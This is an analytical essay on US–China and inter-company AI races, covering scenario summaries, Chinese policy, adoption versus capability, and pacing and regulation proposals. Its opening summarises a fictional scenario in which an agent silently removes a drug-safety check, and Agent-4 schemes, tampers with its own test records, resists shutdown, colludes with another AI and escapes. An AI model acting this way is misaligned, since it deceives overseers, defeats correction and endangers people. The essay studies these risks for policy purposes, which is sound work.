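*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Both are a month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind until Chinese agents steal OpenBrain's Agent-2.

None of the three American companies dares to slow down, because any that did would lose to the other two. They also need money for chips and power, so they release capable agents early. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's agent to update the software that dispenses drugs. To make the software faster, the agent removes a safety check that rarely matters, and four patients in intensive care die. According to its logs, the agent had identified the risk but didn't report it to the engineers. After protests, Congress requires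 the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%.

Elaris wants to protect its reputation for reliability, so it keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer than its rivals do. It later borrows NeuroMorph's research and produces Elara-3, which is mostly aligned. OpenBrain, still in the lead, uses 3% of its compute for safety and ends up with the scheming Agent-4.

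When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, Elaris and NeuroMorph merge. The president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, which is an easier choice than in *AI 2027* because another American company has a usable model. In November the president forces OpenBrain to sell most of its compute to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its own compute to alignment and control.

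By then Agent-4 has escaped. It let Chinese hackers steal it, made an alliance with DeepCent's AI and copied itself around the world. More than a dozen countries that fear American dominance start using it. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American progress continues. In December the three AIs agree that DeepCent's AI will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. An arms-control treaty follows, which at first shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute. The White House knows about the division of space, but most of the other governments that sign don't.

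Humanity survives and keeps the Earth. The scenario's lead writer says that having close rivals increases the pressure to race, leads to earlier public release, and produces a wider variety of AI systems. The added pressure changes little in the story, since OpenBrain already spends only 3% on alignment without a close American rival. Early release helps because the unemployment and the hospital deaths prepare the public and the government to act on the memo.

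The effect of variety is harder to judge. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of aligning its AI. If three companies try independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds, but a 97% chance that at least one fails. The result then depends on whether an aligned AI can contain a misaligned one. Real companies copy each other's methods, which would make their failures less independent than this calculation assumes.

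We can't credit humanity's survival to competition between companies, because the scenario changes other things too. Agent-4 resists being shut down, alignment is slightly easier, and the American government is more competent. The writer is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar events often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. A version with three close companies and an Agent-4 that shut down quietly would better test what the rivals contribute.

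The story shows that competition between companies can end while competition between states gets worse. The American companies have effectively merged by November, and the threats of nuclear war come after that.

### Is China's government racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and Chinese policy documents mostly support them. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were largely industrial, such as a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time), and did not include building superintelligence.

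The best documentary evidence on the other side dates from April 2023, when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which might just mean chatbots and similar products. The following month, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the same thing, covering computing power, data, practical uses and regulation, which would fit either translation.

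At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications and warned of unprecedented risks. China's main AI policy since then aims to get industries to adopt the technology.

China's chip policy is also good evidence that its government is not racing to reach superintelligence within two or three years. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, one of the better AI chips the United States still allowed China to import. A government that expected superintelligence that soon would probably have taken every chip it could get. The policy is still consistent with a longer race, since a government that wanted its own chip industry by the 2030s might refuse foreign chips.

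Specialists disagree about whether this record shows China racing towards AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have argued for several years that China is serious about general intelligence. They point to state-backed institutes in Beijing and Wuhan that are working on AI modelled on the brain, or on AI that learns through a body. If those approaches worked, counting chips for large language models would underestimate China's effort. Jacob Helberg, then a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, and the commission recommended an American programme like the Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees, and traces the race story mainly to American sources.

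Hannas's evidence shows that China funds research into general intelligence, but not that it has a crash programme to build superintelligence first. Helberg's claim depends on such a programme existing, and there is little public evidence of one. But public documents are poor evidence about secret projects. Germany's scientists knew little about the Manhattan Project, and a Chinese equivalent wouldn't appear in a policy plan.

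Several American companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, and people on both sides also tend to compare this with the modest goals in Chinese government documents. It would be fairer to compare companies with companies. Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has called AGI the company's goal. The American and Chinese governments both want their country to lead in AI, but neither is publicly running a project to build superintelligence. On present evidence, the race to superintelligence is mostly among companies, some of them Chinese.

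### When governments take over the laboratories

The usual reply is that the contest between companies and the contest between states will merge, because no government will leave AI to private companies if it becomes as powerful as it does in these scenarios. They merge to some degree in both endings of *AI 2027*, and within a year in the three-company scenario.

Governments already have much of the power they would need to direct AI laboratories without building their own. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start.

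But stopping a company is different from deciding what it builds. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government chose the product, bought all of it and took on the risk, so DuPont did not have to compete for customers. AI companies still choose their own products and sell them to the public. Treasury Secretary Bessent treats them as private businesses when he refuses to take responsibility for what they build, which would be hard to do if the government directed their research.

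Treating the race between companies and the race between states as a single contest may be right in a future crisis but not today, because a government takeover of the companies would change which remedies work. An antitrust exemption would be pointless once the companies belonged to one national project. A treaty would become easier to apply, since the government that signed it would also control the laboratory.

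A government takeover might not end rivalry between laboratories. The United States already had a government laboratory designing nuclear weapons at Los Alamos when it opened another at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly because officials thought competition would produce better bombs sooner.

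## Is the race for the most capable AI or for the widest use?

Companies and countries can compete to build the most advanced AI first (a capability race) or to put good-enough AI to work in more factories, offices and hospitals than their rivals (an adoption race). A capability race has an end if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but an adoption race has no end because a country stays ahead only while its economy gets more out of AI than other economies do.

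Most race scenarios are about capability. If national power depends more on adoption, the United States and China could compete intensely and still have little reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

### Why the inventor doesn't always win

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the best-known case for adoption in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) and in a book from the same year. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which many industries can use. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he argues that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were better at diffusion, or spreading a technology into everyday use across an economy, even if they didn't monopolise the newest inventions. He credits education and training for much of their success.

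The rise of American industry in the late nineteenth century is one of his main cases. British engineers had built many of the first precision machine tools, and German chemists led the newest science-based industry, synthetic dyes. But American manufacturers used machine tools most widely, cutting metal parts so accurately that any part would fit any product of the same model, first in guns and later in sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

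This depended more on thousands of competent mechanics than on a few brilliant inventors. In 1862 Congress passed the Morrill Act, which gave states land to sell to fund colleges of agriculture and the "mechanic arts". Two years later William Sellers, a Philadelphia toolmaker, proposed a standard screw thread. The navy and the railways adopted it, so a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another. By 1913 Americans produced roughly a fifth more per hour of work than the British, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

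Skills weren't the only cause. The United States also had plentiful raw materials, a huge home market behind tariffs, and high wages that made machines worth buying. So the case is good evidence that a country can overtake the inventor of a technology, but weaker evidence that training was the reason. Overtaking Britain also took about 50 years, and American firms could buy or copy British machines, whereas an AI company can keep its best model to itself.

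Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China, although people often use it as if it did. He found that China is much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest, according to ChinaTalk's introduction to an interview about his 2023 paper.

### If AI does its own research

Steam engines helped make more steam engines by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people still had to design every improvement. If AI can design better AI, the country with the best model may get far ahead before how widely each country uses AI has time to matter.

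In a race for the most capable AI, the only adoption that counts is a laboratory's use of its own AI in research. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research at the leading American laboratory, while a Chinese rival's weaker models speed up its research by only 50%. After a year, the American laboratory has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese one 18 months' worth. The gap has grown by six months, and it will grow faster if each new model speeds up research further.

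Advanced AI could also remove the need for the colleges in Ding's argument. A factory that wanted a better production line in 1880 needed engineers, who took years to train. An AI system that could do an engineer's whole job would supply that skill itself, and the number of chips available to run it would limit adoption.

Defenders of Ding can reply, as Arbel and Tokson do, that limits on chips, factories and electricity would soon hold the leader back. They could add that designs for better weapons are useless until somebody builds them. I don't think earlier industrial revolutions can settle this, since no earlier technology did its own research. Ding's pattern is a good guide only if such bottlenecks slow progress before AI can disable a rival's defences.

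### What the two governments have planned

American strategy mixes the race for capability with the race for adoption. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) compares AI with the space race, which did have something like a finish line. But it also predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is closer to a race for adoption. The plan treats slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models.

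The plan's recommendations also cover both races. They include fewer regulations, more data centres, faster adoption in government and the armed forces, and support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The plan has no numerical target for adoption, but it assigns CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to assess the capabilities of rival systems and the adoption of foreign ones, according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

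*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), the Chinese State Council plan usually known as "AI Plus", aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, welfare, government and international cooperation. Universities are also to consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

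The targets are less demanding than they look, because the State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, connected cars and smart watches. China could get much of the way to 70% through people replacing their old phones, even if no factory became more productive.

As well as wide adoption, China's AI Plus initiative calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) considers it an open question whether China prefers wide adoption or has adapted to American limits on the chips it can buy. If the limits explain China's focus on adoption, it might spend more on frontier AI as soon as it had the chips.

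Chinese ministries have since adapted the policy for sectors including energy and education. The manufacturing version, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as examples for the rest. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that strong new Chinese models left US AI policy at a crossroads in July 2026. American officials have since pursued both races. Bessent's call that September for more American open-source models was meant to win users, while action against Chinese copying of American models is meant to protect a lead in capability.

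### Who is ahead?

The answer depends heavily on the measure. For capability, CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) converts the results of its own tests into a gap in months, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a comparison of average scores by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. For use, Luong counts downloads from Hugging Face, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects surveys of adoption.

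| Measure | Figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Months behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026: about 8 (CAISI) | Models that companies use internally but haven't released |
| Average test scores | Best Chinese models, autumn 2026: about 3% behind (China Daily) | Large differences on the hardest tasks |
| Open-weight downloads | Late 2025: 7 of the 10 most downloaded models were Chinese (Luong) | Closed models, and whether anybody uses what they download |
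| Organisations using generative AI | 2024: China 83%, US 65% (CSIS) | How much they do with it |
| Working-age people using AI | 2025: China 15.4%, US 26.3% (CSIS) | Robots and other AI that runs without a user |

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January for the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a British government institute that measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

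Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. A fellow of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*), but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

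The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. On tests that DeepSeek picked, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. When CAISI added tests that developers couldn't have trained on, the gap was eight months. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so models whose average scores differ by a few per cent can differ greatly in what they can do.

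Averages also differ. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), while Bloomberg Intelligence still put it at 9% in May.

Months are also an unreliable measure of a lead, because AI now advances more in a month than it used to. If METR is right that Anthropic has been advancing at about twice the historical rate, a six-month lead over a rival equals a year of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's four-month gap was about as large, in points on its index, as the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the following spring. So the gap in months can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same or grows. The recent narrowing therefore doesn't refute the argument that AI research by AI will lengthen America's lead.

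China's strength in open-weight models is clearer, but its share of the world's AI use is hard to estimate. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (pieces of text) on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That was more than any other model there. But most users of ChatGPT or Claude never go through OpenRouter, and a cheap model can process a lot of text that has little value. Luong also repeats an investor's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but the investor seems to have meant 80% of start-ups that use open models, which are a minority.

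Surveys of businesses don't show which country is ahead. The 2024 survey that favours China also found that slightly more American organisations had fully implemented generative AI. A McKinsey survey in March 2025 found that 56% of organisations in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI. An organisation might count as using AI if one department drafts its emails with a chatbot. In another McKinsey survey, which China Innovation Watch quotes, 88% of organisations worldwide used AI somewhere, but only 23% were expanding their use of AI agents, and 6% credited AI with more than 5% of their operating profit.

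China and the United States also adopt AI in different sectors. China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, five times as many as the United States. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, reprinted in part in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026), found American companies concentrated in software, health care and research, and Chinese ones in robotics, vehicles and manufacturing. Neither pattern is obviously better. Luong expects factories to generate data that improves the next models, which would compound China's advantage, but that depends on whether firms share the data and whether data from one production line helps train models for use elsewhere.

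### How much of China's progress is copying?

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. Distillation is a standard method, and DeepSeek used it to pass its R1 model's reasoning on to smaller models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

According to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models, but analysts think this only partly explains the narrowing gap. Chinese laboratories have also become very efficient, partly because they have fewer chips. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and expects it to be less useful in practice than its test scores suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it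 well behind the newest American models at hacking. Distillation could explain this weakness, since a model trained on another model's answers learns little about hacking if the original refuses to answer questions about it, but the developer may also have cared more about other skills.

Nobody outside the companies can say how far Chinese models would have got without distillation, but the answer matters to the argument about slowing down. If Chinese models depend on learning from American ones, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would lose less of its lead by stopping alone than people fear. If Chinese progress comes mostly from efficiency, it would continue through an American slowdown.

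### What changes in a scenario

If the race in *AI 2027* were for the widest use, the committee voting on whether to keep using Agent-4 could freeze it for a year without much effect on the American economy. Agent-4 has no customers outside OpenBrain, so hospitals, banks and factories would lose nothing, and they are still working out what to do with earlier models. China is two months behind, but that is a small gap when businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology.

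A longer pause would cause losses if China didn't join it. If Chinese models are six months behind and keep improving at the same pace while American ones stand still for a year, the Chinese models will end up six months ahead. Software companies can switch models in an afternoon, and many would. The American laboratories would bear most of the loss, while their former customers would carry on with Chinese models. A pause could therefore do little harm to a country but ruin the companies that lobby its government.

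Cyberwarfare is an exception, because a country that can find software flaws a few months before its rival might do serious damage in that time, even without a decisive strategic advantage. But the rival's safety also depends on how quickly its hospitals and power companies install patches, so even here a lead in capability is worth less against a country that is good at adoption.

An adoption race moves the danger from the laboratory to the places where people use AI. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in a million tasks, a company testing it may never see one, but once the agent is doing a million tasks a day across the economy, there will be about one a day. The four hospital deaths in the AI Futures Project's three-company scenario happen this way. Subsidies and adoption targets reward officials for getting AI into use, whether or not anyone has checked it properly.

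Open-weight models make careless use harder to correct. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The other growing risk is dependence on suppliers. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and capable. If relations with China broke down, Airbnb could keep running its copy, but it might lose updates and would have to trust that nobody had hidden anything in it. With a closed American model, the owner or the US government can switch it off, as foreign users found during the 18-day shutdown of June 2026. Countries with no frontier developer have to choose between these risks, so they have a stake in the race too. *AI 2040* also favours spreading AI widely, but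 to keep any one country or company from becoming too powerful.

Rivals need less from each other in a race for the widest use of AI. Neither has to stop the other's laboratories, and a Chinese factory that becomes more productive doesn't make an American one less productive, although the two may compete for export markets. Shared accident reports and common tests for AI agents would help both, and neither would have to reveal its most advanced research.

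### Who pays for the frontier?

The two races are hard to separate because customers pay for frontier AI. According to CSIS, expectations of large productivity gains justify record American investment in frontier AI. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies (another estimate for China was as high as $98 billion). No company could raise such sums just to be first to superintelligence, because investors expect millions of businesses to buy the product.

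The spending has also become important to the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman calculated that American economic growth in the first half of 2025 was only 0.1% excluding investment in computing equipment and software, a figure CSIS repeats. That gives a president a reason to maintain the spending even if China dropped out of the race.

Adoption can also reduce funding for frontier models. In early 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.2 on a widely used index at a quarter of the price. Researchers at Nvidia, whom Luong cites, argue that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. If buyers settle for models like these, the leading laboratories will have less money to train bigger ones. Chinese companies couldn't have bought all the chips they wanted, so China's much lower spending doesn't show that an adoption strategy is cheap.

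Even if customers settled for cheaper models, companies would still need huge numbers of chips to serve them, and many of those chips can also train new models. If a government paused frontier training but let adoption continue, its companies would have far more compute a few years later. If the pause then failed, the capability race would restart at a much higher speed.

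## Could AI be made safe without an agreement between states?

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States has an aligned AI six months before it signs a treaty with China. AI could be made safe without an agreement in at least five ways. The leading developer could use part of its lead to work on safety. A government could restrain its own companies while its rival's companies continue. Safety could prove so useful, or take so little effort, that developers adopt it even while racing. Defences could improve faster than attacks. Or states could deter each other's reckless projects by threatening to sabotage them.

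### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can pause improvements to its AI to work on alignment and security. If the follower keeps its usual pace, the leader stays ahead only if the delay is shorter than its lead. A developer with an eight-month lead would still be five months ahead after a three-month delay, but four months behind after a twelve-month delay. Working at half speed for six months counts as a three-month delay.

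A follower who copies the leader also slows down when the leader does. If the leader stops and the follower continues at a fraction, r, of its usual speed, the follower needs L/r months to close a lead of L months. The leader therefore stays ahead if it pauses for less time than that. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the employees' open letter of July 2026, puts America's raw lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. With a six-month lead, that would make r about a half.

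Nobody has measured r, and it could rise during a long pause as Chinese developers put more work into their own ideas. The bigger unknown is d, because a leader can't tell beforehand how long alignment will take and may use up its whole lead before finding out.

Theft could also wipe out the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have the same AI soon afterwards. Slowing capability work while rushing to improve security might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

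The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the frontrunner can pause alone, but this never happens when rivals are level. American AI companies are nearly level with one another, so a single company could pause for much less time than the country could before losing its lead.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety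 projects. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

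Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that stopping pretraining for six weeks while other research and development continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so it produces a wide range of possible delays.

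The estimate is probably low because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks looking for better methods with the models they already have. A training run that starts in January can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Lifland thinks the estimate understates the delay a little. It also covers only the halt to pretraining, and moving 100 people out of capability work should lengthen the delay.

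If Lifland is right, d in the lead budget is a few days rather than six weeks. Anthropic then gives up almost none of its lead but also gains almost no extra time before AI becomes dangerous. The delay could still help with security, since nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in place throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

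A two-week wait can do more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model is then developed with help from an older assistant than it would otherwise have had, and the lost time adds up. But Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's because both used the AI Futures Project's model.

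In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. Anthropic's voluntary steps fall far short of that, and its rivals can ignore them.

### Rules for one country's companies

A law would slow all of a country's developers together, so none of them would lose customers to another for being careful. The November plan that Amodei wants Congress to consider has five parts:

- Companies assess the risks, including those from misalignment and poor security, whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
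- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine frontier models.
- The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September become compulsory.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let individual US states set stricter rules and would let companies be sued for carelessness even if they had obeyed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

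The waiting period requires proof of when it began. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that only one exact set of weights could have produced. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already loose. The developer could still train the next version during the wait, because if training paused, better methods would accumulate and the next model would be a bigger jump.

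Lifland supports Amodei's first three parts and likes the waiting period but wants it longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement from January 2027.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a popular kind of rule, similar to Amodei's fifth part, that requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Since nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies might then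 carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

The AI Futures Project prefers, at least at first, rules that an auditor can check by counting. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25%. A company that used the 25% for capability work would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor. Another option is to allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

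The group's more ambitious suggestion is to limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1% a month. In its worked example, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation by the United States alone cuts that to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. A 1% monthly limit is roughly consistent with the 40% figure, since three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together reach 42%. But regulation is meant to lengthen that period, and over 30 months the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

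These numbers are illustrative and depend on somebody being able to measure the risk, but they show how little safety the group expects from one country acting alone. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

National rules work only while the country is far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down. The group thinks the United States could slow down for about a year before China caught up, and could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. China might also follow the American example, since it wants safe AI as well.

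*AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious regulation at home. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chinese officials could observe rules already in force, which they couldn't do with a promise to slow down later.

Anthropic, in a post with two scenarios for 2028, argues instead that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its lead in compute, partly through tighter export controls. The two approaches can conflict, because a country that slows its own companies while cutting off its rival's access to chips may appear to be protecting its lead. Several Chinese commentators read the American debate that September this way.

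### When safety pays for itself

If safety costs no time, d is zero and even evenly matched rivals can adopt it without falling behind. One precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it. It later helped to make ChatGPT useful enough to sell, and competitors adopted it without any treaty.

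Amodei hopes for more of this through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Competition for recruits and customers can encourage companies to adopt safety practices that those people can see and that cost little. Buyers will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete their files, because they notice when it does. But they can't see whether a model is hiding its real goals, so a misaligned model that behaved well until it had enough power would seem to them like an excellent product.

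Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety. The second doesn't make up for the first if the best safety practices are still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

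Kokotajlo compares AI to cars. Seat belts and airbags cost money, so nobody can sell a safe car without spending money on safety. He thinks aligned AI will carry a similar "safety tax", part of which is extra development time, and that nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

A company could pay part of that tax without slowing its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra compute for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but the laboratory knows more about safety by then. In the main calibration, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best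 rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

Moving compute from customers to safety would give them slower or weaker service, though, and in Gan's model a regulator decides how much service they may lose. A company that did this alone could lose customers, and the income that pays for its chips, to a rival with more compute to spare. The move would protect its technical lead but not its sales. The safety benefit also depends on how much extra compute improves safety research, which is an assumption of the model.

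### Better defences and threats of sabotage

States could also live with dangerous AI that others control if their defences improved faster than the threats. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This would require defenders to have good AI at least as early as attackers, and to use it everywhere. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards catch up. Such a pause can give defenders some time.

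Defenders often fail to apply a fix they already have. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, which hadn't installed the fix or were running versions of Windows too old for it. AI could write fixes much faster, but a hospital would still have to install them without breaking its scanners.

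Kokotajlo thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attack may have the advantage over defence. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna had designed a vaccine within days. The first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began only that December, because trials and manufacturing took most of the year. If AI could design both viruses and vaccines instantly, most of that delay would remain.

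Better defences also do little against an AI that escapes its developer's control. If that AI is the most capable in existence, the defenders have to rely on less capable systems.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to damage its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. This doesn't require trust, but rivals must be able to see a dangerous project in time, reach it, and agree roughly on what counts as dangerous. If an intelligence explosion depends on better algorithms running in many ordinary data centres, rivals may have little warning and no obvious target. A state might also mistake routine training for a bid for dominance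 and start a war. Even successful sabotage only delays a project, so somebody would still have to solve alignment during the delay.

### Steps that need no trust

Rivals can also make each other safer through measures that are worth taking whether or not the other side responds. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If an AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, American officials would want a quick way to explain that they hadn't sent it. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

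Sharing alignment methods, as Rendall and colleagues recommend, helps a leader even if a rival shares nothing in return. The leader should withhold methods that mainly make AI more capable, though the two are often hard to separate. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, a partial improvement in safety can tempt a rival to deploy sooner. IFP recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability, and prepare ways to verify later commitments. Both governments could do this before deciding whether they want a treaty.

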